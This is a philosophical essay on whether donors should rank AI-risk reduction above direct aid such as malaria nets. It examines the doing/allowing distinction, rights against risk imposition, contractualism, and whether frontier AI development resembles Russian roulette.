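# AI risk or direct aid: what wrongful risk and duties of rescue imply for ranking causes

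## The two arguments and the ideas they rest on

Cause ranking means ordering problems by how strong a reason people have to spend money or effort on them. Donors and philosophers disagree about how to rank direct aid and the reduction of AI risk. Direct aid is help that reliably reduces serious harm to people in present need, such as malaria nets. AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Much of the debate is about which cause does more good per dollar, but many people hold moral views on which the amount of good is not all that matters. On these views, some acts are wrong even when they would have better results, and a person in need can have a claim to our help even if we could help more people elsewhere. Such views support two arguments with opposite conclusions. One starts from the danger that AI developers, the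 companies that build the most capable AI systems, impose on everyone else, and the other starts from the duty to rescue.

A donor with $1 million can give it to a charity that buys malaria nets or to researchers who try to make AI systems safe. Real donors face this choice, including Coefficient Giving, which funds both kinds of work. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the funder will give the foundation any shares it receives from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, to keep its own AI policy work credibly independent. Even a donor who supports both causes has to decide where the next dollar goes.

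### How an expected-value ranking decides

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. To compare nets with AI safety work this way, the donor has to know what a given outcome costs, how probable it is and how many people it affects.

The figures for nets are fairly good. *Our Top Charities*, a list of programmes recommended by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for the money GiveWell directed to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024. The figures for GiveWell's other three top charities range from $3,500 to $4,500. At $5,500 a life, the donor's million saves about 180 people.

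A net costs only about $6, but saving a life costs far more because most nets don't prevent a death. GiveWell (2021) illustrated this with an older example from Guinea, where it estimated that saving a life cost $4,500. That sum bought 1,001 nets, of which about 795 were used, protecting 1,431 people. Without the nets, about 12 of those people would have died each year from any cause. The nets reduced that number to about 11.4 and lasted 2.1 years on average, so they averted 1.3 deaths. GiveWell lowered this to one to account for other funders, who move some of their money elsewhere when a donor pays for nets.

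The most recent large grant looks somewhat cheaper. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to avert 67,000 deaths, or one for roughly every $4,100. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* recounts how GiveWell's staff checked whether nets work there. They compared households that lived near each other on opposite sides of a provincial border, only one of which had recently received nets. Child deaths were lower on the side with nets. The size of the benefit is still uncertain. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant does about 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, but the middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. The cost of averting a death may also rise. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations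 for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving would put $4.5 billion into GiveWell's recommendations over three years, and acknowledged that more funding lowers what each further dollar achieves.

AI safety work lacks this kind of evidence. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) acknowledge this in *The case for strong longtermism* and offer estimates they consider conservative. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. At that rate, the donor's $1 million lowers it by one in a hundred million.

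The value of that reduction in risk depends on whom the donor counts. About eight billion people are alive today, and a hundred-millionth of that is 80, fewer than the nets would save. Greaves and MacAskill count future people too. Their most cautious estimate is 100 trillion future lives, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years. On that estimate, the donor's million does as much good as saving a million lives. Their main estimate, a trillion trillion future lives, raises the figure to ten quadrillion. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the figure for living people alone rises from 80 to 4,000.

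So by this method, AI safety work wins easily if future people count, but may not if they don't. The cost figure is the weakest part of the calculation. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the only major foundation focused on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it, and they call this neglect crucial to their case. A donor in 2026 cannot assume that another million dollars still buys as much.

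Greaves and MacAskill also think their conclusion does not depend on consequentialism, the view that results alone settle what is right. They outline an argument that any plausible non-consequentialist theory would give the far future a similar priority. The two arguments examined here instead rely on distinctions that an expected-value ranking ignores, and neither centres on multiplying probabilities by values.

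### Doing harm and allowing it

The doing–allowing distinction is the view that there is stronger reason against doing harm than against allowing equal harm. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, which draws on the philosopher Frances Kamm, illustrates it with two cases. In both, Maria is driving to hospital and will die if she is late. In the first case, she passes Wilfred, who lies injured by the road and will die without help, but stopping for him would make her late. In the second, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and Maria can get through only by running him over. One of them lives and the other dies in either case, yet most people think that Maria may drive past the injured Wilfred but may not run over the trapped one.

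Philosophers have tried to say both where the line between doing and allowing harm falls and why it matters. On Philippa Foot's account, an agent does harm if she starts the sequence of events that leads to it or keeps that sequence going, and allows harm if she fails to stop the sequence or removes something that was holding it back. The distinction can be hard to apply. Carlsmith repeats an example from Jeff McMahan in which a financial adviser is on his way to make a life-saving donation that he wrongly believes his client wants to make, and the client calls to correct him. It is hard to say whether the client has killed someone or let someone die.

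Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the distinction by appeal to rights. Quinn thought that a morality that decided everything by weighing interests would not treat a person's body as their own. Fiona Woollard, whose book on the subject starts from Foot's account of sequences, extended this idea. She argued that something truly belongs to a person only if morality protects it from harm by others and from unlimited demands that the person use it to benefit others. This explains why Maria may not crush Wilfred and why she need not give up her life to save him. A review of the book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), praises it but doubts that her way of drawing the line captures every clear case of doing harm.

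Carlsmith's own objection is more basic than the problem cases, because it targets the idea that the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself. Wilfred loses the same thing whether Maria kills him or lets him die, and he would give up nothing he values to die in one way rather than the other. If the difference does not matter to Wilfred, Carlsmith asks, why should Maria have to die for it? One can still defend the distinction on practical grounds, for example that people live together better under a strict rule against killing and a looser one about helping. Those who think the difference matters in itself can answer that Wilfred has a right against being killed but no right against being left to die, and that a right need not depend on how much its holder loses. Carlsmith finds that answer arbitrary. Much of the disagreement is about whether rights need a further basis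 in what people have reason to care about.

Another objection is that letting someone die sometimes seems as bad as killing, as when a man who wants an inheritance watches a child drown in the bath and does nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Quinn's reply that such examples rest on a misreading of the distinction. The distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and a man who has no justification at all can be as wicked for watching as for killing.

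If the donor buys nets, she allows whatever harm a little more AI safety work would have prevented, and if she funds AI safety, she allows some children to die of malaria. She doesn't do the harm in either case. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025) cites an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good, unlike doing harm, has no special moral significance, so her active help doesn't get special weight either. The distinction between doing and allowing harm can therefore affect her decision only through what somebody else is doing.

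### Constraints and duties of aid

A constraint is a moral rule against an act that holds even when the act would have better results overall, such as the rule that stops Maria on the bridge. Philosophers disagree about how firm constraints are. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) explain in *Deontological ethics* that Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, while other writers allow a constraint to be overridden, especially when nothing else would avert a catastrophe.

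Constraints bind the person who would break them, so philosophers often call them "agent-centered", a label found in the Encyclopedia.com entry *Deontological Ethics*. Suppose two other drivers are about to run over two other people, and Maria could stop both drivers by running over Wilfred. She still may not do it, because the constraint forbids her to kill. If it instead required her to minimize killings, she ought to run him over. Wilfred's right holds against Maria whatever other drivers do, so she may not use his body to prevent killings, just as she may not use it to cross the bridge.

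Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm by one's own action. If a constraint forbids AI developers to impose a grave risk on the public, it binds the developers but not the donor, who builds nothing. She is a bystander, someone who did not create a threat but could help to avert it, and the constraint does not by itself require her to reduce how often other people break it. If she has a special reason to stop the developers, it must come from a further principle about what bystanders owe to the victims of wrongdoing. Carlsmith's cases suggest that such a principle may exist, because it seems that a passer-by may stop Maria from driving over Wilfred but may not force her to help him at the roadside. But being permitted to intervene does not by itself give the donor a stronger reason to spend money on intervening.

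A bystander certainly can have a duty of aid, which works differently from a constraint. Maria can respect everyone's right not to be killed simply by not killing anyone. Nobody can help everyone, so people who take duties of aid seriously have to choose whom to help, and a cause ranking gives them a principle for choosing. A duty to help Wilfred also doesn't require Maria to give up her life, whereas the constraint against killing him holds even if obeying it means she will die.

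A duty to aid can still be strict when fulfilling it requires little sacrifice. The duty of easy rescue is the duty to save someone from serious harm in such cases, and its standard illustration is Peter Singer's child drowning in a shallow pond. A person can accept this duty and also believe that killing is worse than letting die. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002) says that if allowing harm is just as bad as doing it, rich countries' failure to prevent millions of child deaths in poor countries calls for an outcry. GiveWell (2026) estimates that more than four million young children still die each year in low- and middle-income countries, and thinks most of these deaths are preventable.

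### The arguments, premise by premise

The argument from wrongful risk puts AI first:

1. AI developers impose a grave risk on everyone.
2. It is wrong of them to do so.
3. Bystanders have stronger reason to stop a wrong than to prevent a comparable natural harm.
4. The deaths that direct aid prevents are natural harms.

Therefore bystanders, donors among them, should rank AI risk above direct aid.

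People who make this argument often leave premise 4 unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. If deaths from poverty also result from wrongdoing, premise 3 gives the donor no reason to prefer AI safety work.

The argument from rescue puts direct aid first. It uses the idea of a claim, which is one person's moral call on our help, stronger the more that person stands to gain or lose:

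5. People must save others from serious harm when they can do so at small cost to themselves.
6. People in present need have the strongest claims to such help.
7. Claims that rest on a small chance of avoiding a remote harm do not compete with these, however many people hold them.

Therefore donors should rank direct aid above AI risk.

Premise 2 requires an account of when exposing people to a risk wrongs them, and the next section sets out the main candidates. The section after it applies them to frontier AI development and examines the factual claim in premise 1. Premise 3, on bystanders, and premise 4, on whether deaths from poverty are natural harms, then have a section each. Even if all four premises hold, they don't settle what the donor should fund. Money for safety research might make her complicit in the developers' wrong, or it might cover costs that the developers ought to pay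 themselves. Three further sections address this question, covering complicity, who should pay for safety, and strategy.

The question about premise 5 is whether the duty of rescue extends beyond identifiable emergencies to preventing catastrophes. Premises 6 and 7 depend on whether many weak claims can together outweigh a strong one. The section on the anti-aggregative case for direct aid covers that dispute, including the contractualist view that an act is wrong if it cannot be justified to each person it affects. Another section examines the words "small" and "remote" in premise 7, which describe AI risk poorly if people alive today face a high chance of dying from it. The section on moral uncertainty covers what a donor should do with her million if she still doesn't know which argument is right.

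## When exposing people to a risk wrongs them

Premise 2 of the argument from wrongful risk depends on when exposing people to a risk wrongs them, which most moral rules leave open. A rule against killing forbids Maria to run over Wilfred, but it doesn't settle whether she may squeeze past him with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* connects this gap with philosophers' focus on cases in which everyone knows what will happen. Principles that fit those cases are often hard to extend to uncertain ones.

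The two simplest extensions both fail. If the rule forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it permits firing a gun at someone's head, because guns sometimes misfire. If it forbids every act with some chance of killing, it forbids driving. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2012) argues that the second failure is typical of non-consequentialist ethics. Many of its principles, in Fried's view, covertly add up harms and benefits, and the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. The accounts below try to escape that dilemma.

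### A right against risk

One answer is that people have a right that others not expose them to risk. Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, introduces this right with a game of Russian roulette. A loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B while B is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire and B never finds out. B isn't harmed, but A seems to have violated B's rights. A can't justify the game by how much he enjoyed it, a bystander could justifiably have used force to stop him, and the state could justifiably punish him.

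It is harder to say what B has lost. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, thinks B loses autonomy. Laying traps where B might walk takes away some of B's safe options, even if B never steps in one, and imposing a risk does something similar. Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to a city dweller's autonomy, so not every risk reduces autonomy. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site that discusses legal scholarship, objects that risks "limit" people's options only metaphorically. The roulette case partly supports this objection, since B wakes up with the same options as before.

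Whatever its basis, a right against risk has to leave room for everyday life. Even making toast carries a tiny risk of a fire that kills a neighbour. The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that making toast infringes the neighbour's right, but denies that infringing a right is always wrong. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take a life-saving drug from another person's stockpile without asking. McCarthy thinks people may likewise infringe a right against risk when their reasons sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person who holds it. Smith finds it jarring that a wish for toast could outweigh a right.

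McCarthy also has to explain why A may make toast but may not play a much safer version of roulette on B. Suppose A picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. If A fires at B, B's chance of dying is one in 600,000, and with enough revolvers it would be lower than the chance of a fatal toaster fire. A still may not pull the trigger, so a low probability is not enough to make a risk permissible. Following a suggestion by Judith Jarvis Thomson, McCarthy says that the roulette player intends to impose a risk and the person making toast does not. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays the safer game on B because somebody has promised him toast for it. He wants only the toast, but what he does is hardly better. Smith proposes separating risk as probability from a second kind of risk that depends on what normally happens.

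### Limits and weights

A right against risk could apply only when the probability of harm is above some limit. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* repeats Robert Nozick's objection that a tradition on which stealing a penny violates someone's rights has no lower limit for harms, so it has no obvious basis for a lower limit on probabilities. A limit also gives people a reason to spread danger among more people. In an example of McCarthy's, A can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with B, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming B, or in a river with a million people downstream, each of whom then faces a one-in-a-million chance of harm. If the limit lies between these probabilities, A violates B's right by using the pond but violates nobody's right by using the river, even though the chance of harming at least one person downstream is about 63%.

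Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a further problem for limits. They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A rescuer can stop the skier only by shooting, but doesn't know whether the skier is doing this on purpose. Suppose that killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden, and that the rescuer may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below a limit of 5%. If that chance is 4%, the rescuer may shoot. The rescuer may also shoot a second skier who threatens another ten people and is also 4% likely to be innocent. But if the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the two shootings together are impermissible even though each is permissible on its own. With seventeen skiers, the chance of killing at least one innocent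 person passes 50%.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer that constraints protect individual people. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being an innocent victim, and the pair is not a further person with rights of its own. This solves the puzzle if constraints are owed to each person separately. But it doesn't protect the people along the river, because their individual risks are tiny and, on this view, can't be added up.

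A single probability limit for all harms is implausible. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine a button that brings its user a modest benefit and has a chance of killing one person that falls just below the limit. If the button would instead kill a million people with the same probability, the user should reconsider. In *Absolutist AI*, which proposes building absolute prohibitions into AI systems, Barrington (2023) addresses this by having the agent multiply the probability of a violation by its seriousness and round the result to zero only if it is small. This permits a drive to the shops but may rule out a small risk of killing a billion people. Someone could still divide one certain killing into many acts that each carry a small risk, so Barrington suggests rounding less generously once an agent has already taken some risk.

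*In Dubious Battle* (Lazar 2018) rejects thresholds and instead weights a constraint by the chance of breaking it. Suppose that killing someone counts ten times as heavily as letting someone die. A 4% chance of killing then counts as much as letting 0.4 people die, and two such acts count as much as letting 0.8 die. The combined weight is just the sum of the separate weights, so the puzzle about the skiers disappears. But the constraint no longer rules out any act outright. A large enough benefit can justify any chance of killing, and so can many small benefits, unless the theory restricts which benefits count. This is close to what Fried describes as adding under another name.

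### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and argues that a greater total benefit is not enough to override it. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and the only person who can repair the leak has a 90% chance of dying in the attempt. The alternative is to release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom would face a 0.1% chance of death. Sending the repairman would result in 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas in ten, but Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker may still refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

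Requiring everyone's consent doesn't work either, since any resident could then veto everyone else's driving. We also can't require each separate risk to benefit the person exposed to it, because a stranger's car trip usually doesn't benefit the pedestrians it endangers.

Hansson's solution is to look at the whole system of risks. Pedestrians accept some danger from other people's cars and may also drive. People who live near one factory bear its pollution and use goods from another, whose pollution falls on its own neighbours. Such an exchange could still be unjust, for instance if a lower class did all the dangerous work and was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore proposes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.

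Hansson's rule explains why people may drive but may not play Russian roulette on a sleeping person, even at very low risk, since the sleeper gains nothing from any practice of roulette. Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and its implications depend heavily on what makes a system equitable. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to future generations, who bear risks from people alive today but cannot impose any in return.

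### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists ask whether one can justify an act to each person it affects. When outcomes are uncertain, they can judge people's complaints ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by how each person fares in the end. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the difference with an example from Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors produce one of three vaccines.

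| Vaccine | What it does | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs | 0 |
| 2 | Gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 |
| 3 | Keeps 999,000 children healthy but fails 1,000 whom the doctors can identify beforehand | 1,000 |

Judged ex post, vaccine 1 is better than vaccine 2. Some child will almost certainly die under vaccine 2, and that child has a stronger complaint than anyone left with a paralysed leg. Frick instead asks what is best for each child beforehand. Rüger illustrates this by giving full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 2 is then worth 9.99 to each child, so someone who cared about only one child, whichever child that was, would choose it. Afterwards, the doctors can tell every family that they did what was best for its child on the evidence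 they had. If they chose vaccine 3, they could not say this to the families of the thousand identified children.

The ex ante view can also permit driving and flying, which the ex post view may forbid because somebody will eventually die. Rüger says that T. M. Scanlon, the best-known contractualist, at first judged complaints ex post but later changed his position, crediting Frick.

Rüger objects that the ex ante view gives too much weight to not knowing who the victim will be. Suppose a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot at the weakest box or shoot at the other 25. The hostage in the weakest box would die if shot at. The other 25 would survive behind thicker glass but be disfigured, leaving them with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists will favour shooting at the other 25. If the boxes are opaque,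 each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed when the villain shoots at the weakest box, so that option has an expected value of about 9.62 for each of them. Shooting at the other boxes has an expected value of about 9.52. The ex ante view now favours killing the person in the weakest box, although the only change is that nobody can see who it is. Rüger concludes that contractualists should repair the ex post view instead. The section on the anti-aggregative case for direct aid returns to this dispute and applies it to claims to aid.

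### The paralysis argument

These accounts mostly deal with risks that people can foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what follows if a constraint against harm covers all the distant effects of an act. For example, a drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so the trip may lead to the birth of different people, who will have children of their own and cause or prevent accidents. Over the centuries, the trip will probably cause many deaths and prevent about as many.

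A consequentialist can let these effects cancel out, but someone who thinks that harms count for more than benefits cannot. MacAskill and Mogensen show this with a pair of magic dice. Rolling them pays a dollar, but also saves a life if the roll is low and kills someone if it is high. On ordinary non-consequentialist views, it is wrong to roll them.

Driving to the shops amounts to rolling such dice many times. Suppose a trip will eventually cause 100 deaths and prevent 100 others, and that causing a death counts twice as much as saving a life. The trip then scores 100 for the lives saved and minus 200 for the deaths, a total of minus 100. If the driver stays at home, similar numbers of people will die and survive, but she merely allows these outcomes, so they cancel out. This comparison relies on the claim, mentioned earlier, that actively doing good has no special weight. It seems to follow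 that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd and conclude that believers in constraints have to change some other part of their view.

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, defends constraints but rejects the obvious reply that unforeseeable effects don't count. The driver cannot foresee who will die, or when, but she can foresee that someone will. Likewise, it is wrong to pour a chemical into a well if you know it will turn poisonous, even if you don't know when. An act can also be wrong when other people's choices come between it and the harm. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that an arms trader shouldn't sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even though the dictator will give the orders and could buy the weapons elsewhere.

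A more promising reply uses the ex ante view. For any particular future person, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one, so it makes nobody's prospects worse. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone might have a better chance of survival with this ambulance, but buying it still seems wrong.

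Unruh thinks the reply can still hold in this case. She imagines a rock that is likely to fall from a motorway bridge. Ann swaps it for an identical one that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the new rock kills a driver, Ann has caused that death, but she has not put any driver in more danger than before. Swapping the rocks is much easier to justify than placing one on an empty rail, and everyday acts are more like the swap. The ambulance is different because it adds a danger of being run over and offsets it with a better chance of rescue. On Unruh's view, a constraint forbids adding a harm of one kind even when a benefit of another kind compensates for it.

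Unruh's answer depends on how we sort harms into kinds. If all road deaths are one kind of harm, the ambulance may reduce that kind of harm. But she explains why the paralysis argument need not weaken a constraint against large, foreseeable risks. Building something that raises everyone's chance of dying is like placing a new rock on the rail.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different response to the paralysis argument. They suggest that people may act when they aim to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction, because the expected long-run good can then justify the act. Nearly everything a person does would then have to serve future generations. A donor who accepted this would have a reason to prioritize preventing catastrophe over direct aid even if nobody were imposing the risk wrongfully. If Unruh is right, the paralysis argument provides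 no such reason.

### People who do not exist yet

Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, asks whether a risk can wrong people who have not been born. In an example Kumar takes from Derek Parfit, a community buries nuclear waste to enjoy a somewhat higher standard of living for a century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people develop a disease that kills them at about 40. The policy changed who was born, so these people would never have existed without it. Their lives are worth living, so it is hard to say how the policy made them worse off, a difficulty philosophers call the non-identity problem.

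Kumar replies that risk never depends on exactly who someone is. A driver's chance of dying on a motorway depends on how often people like her die there. Likewise, the community can know that it is endangering whoever lives near the waste, and those people will have ordinary reasons not to want to die at 40. The community owes them a justification, and being slightly richer for a century is not a good enough one. Parfit had objected that these people might waive any right against the policy, since they are glad to be alive. Kumar answers that they can be glad and still blame the community for ignoring their interests when it chose the policy.

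Extinction is different, because it would prevent future people from existing. Kumar does not count existence among the interests that future people can appeal to, and accepts that a policy can be wrong without wronging anyone if its potential victims never exist. On this view, an extinction risk can wrong only the people who are alive to face it, so the trillions of possible future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's estimates do not add to the number of people wronged.

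### Tests that most accounts share

These accounts disagree about what makes a risk wrongful, but they make many of the same facts relevant. They suggest six tests, which the next section applies to AI developers:

1. Size of the risk: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how many people it threatens. A risk can be small for each person and large for the group, as it is along the river.
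2. Consent: whether the people at risk have agreed to it. Unanimous agreement is too much to ask of drivers, so a risk without consent may still be permissible if it does well on the other tests.
3. A fair share of the benefit: whether each person at risk gains enough from the activity, or from the wider system of risks it belongs to.
4. Alternatives: whether there is a safer way to get the same benefit. Vaccine 2 would be indefensible if the doctors had one that saved every child unharmed.
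5. Precautions: whether those who impose the risk have taken reasonable care to reduce it. Unruh suggests that people accept the risks of building a bridge partly because they assume that the builders have done so.
6. Ability to compensate: whether those who impose the risk could make up for the harm. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines the view that every infringement of a right creates a duty to compensate, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* discusses how contractualists should treat this duty. Nobody can compensate a person who has died, and after an extinction there would be no relatives to pay either.

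## Whether frontier AI development is a wrongful gamble

Critics of AI developers often accuse them of playing Russian roulette with everyone on earth. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison but cites versions of it by Hunt and Yampolskiy from 2023 and by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, from 2024. Russell used it again in February 2026, saying that governments that let private companies play this game are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026). In another interview, which TeamDay's *Stuart Russell* summarises, he complained that the companies play "without our permission". According to Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, public concern rose sharply in September 2026, after an employee of the AI company Anthropic wrote that the leading developers were "gambling with our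 lives".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a global ban on advanced AI because, as Bostrom summarises them, they regard disaster as almost certain. If they are right, hardly anyone would defend developing it. The charge that AI development is like Russian roulette applies even if humanity will probably survive.

The charge is that AI developers wrong everyone by exposing them to a substantial chance of death. On this argument, exposing people to such a chance is wrong unless they have agreed to it or something else justifies it, and in the case of AI, most people have not agreed and nothing else justifies the risk.

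### How large the risk is

A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17% chance of firing. Some heads of AI companies have put the chance of a catastrophe close to that. The table gives their views and those of two prominent researchers, mostly taken from *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

| Person | Chance of catastrophe | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Quoted in September 2026 |
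| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | 10–20% | Quoted in September 2026 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Gives no number | July and September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Quoted in September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | August 2026 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Quoted in September 2026 |

The articles that quote Amodei and Musk don't report when the two first gave these figures. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that Altman thinks AI probably won't kill everyone. In September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026), he called even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". But he also said he did not know how anyone could estimate such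 a risk.

The figures don't all measure the same thing. Scribner notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner also reproduces a survey in which experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. They gave 21.5% for harm from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for harm from false information, so they presumably counted many outcomes far short of extinction.

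Experts also disagree about how soon the danger could arise. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Scribner cites, found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. By September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026).

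Nobody can turn these guesses into a measured probability. But several people who build or used to build the technology think it is about as dangerous as a turn at Russian roulette, and they have little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. Their estimates cover AI as a whole, and any one company adds only part of that risk. This matters when a company argues that others would go ahead without it.

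### What living people stand to gain

Roulette offers the victim nothing, but AI might offer a great deal, so Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might cure most of what kills them, including ageing. Bostrom therefore asks what would be best for people alive today, leaving future generations aside.

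His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds when *x* is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much life AI would add. If it added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to a third.

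Bostrom's 97% compares launching now with never launching, so it isn't a risk he recommends taking. People could instead launch later, when the risk is lower. People would die while waiting, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. But even if AI would end all those deaths at once, a year's delay would save lives on balance if researchers used it to cut the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.8 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 20%, a year of safety work would have to remove just over a twenty-fifth of it.

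Bostrom's more detailed models allow for delay, and for people caring less about their thousandth year of life than about their next ten. In many cases the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn most once they can study the finished system. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who discussed Maria and Wilfred, now works at Anthropic and is less willing to accept the risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argues that medical and economic benefits do not currently justify anyone building superintelligence. He thinks even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years. The two disagree about how long to wait, but neither view supports launching a system early just because a competitor might launch first.

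The person who decides may also accept worse odds than the people exposed to the risk would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors should accept a higher risk. People's interests also conflict over when to launch. According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch, and those who are young and comfortable should want a later one, so no date is best for everybody.

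Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for developing AI quickly. That assumes the new medicine would reach them. People still die of malaria because they lack a cheap bed net, and he leaves open how the gains would be shared between countries. A developer who relied on this defence would have to show that poor people would get the treatments, since they face the same risk of extinction as everyone else.

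If building AI would improve everyone's prospects, however, it would resemble Kamm's ambulance, because it would add a danger of death from AI and make up for it with protection from disease. Contractualists who judge by prospects beforehand could accept that, but Unruh's account forbids it. Surgery also trades one danger for another, but it is acceptable because the patient chooses it, so Bostrom's comparison with surgery again raises the question of consent.

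### Whether anyone has agreed

Hardly anyone has agreed to the risk of extinction from AI. People who use a chatbot have accepted a product, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to the risk, which they would face even if they had refused the product. Requiring unanimous agreement would be too demanding, so the harder question is what could replace it.

A political decision might substitute for each person's consent. Governments set speed limits over some people's objections, and those people can vote and campaign to change them. But a family in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has no vote on what companies in California may build. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person, and that ideally no single government would be either. A favourable opinion poll would not be enough. A majority may accept a danger for themselves, but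 that alone does not entitle them to accept it for people who would refuse.

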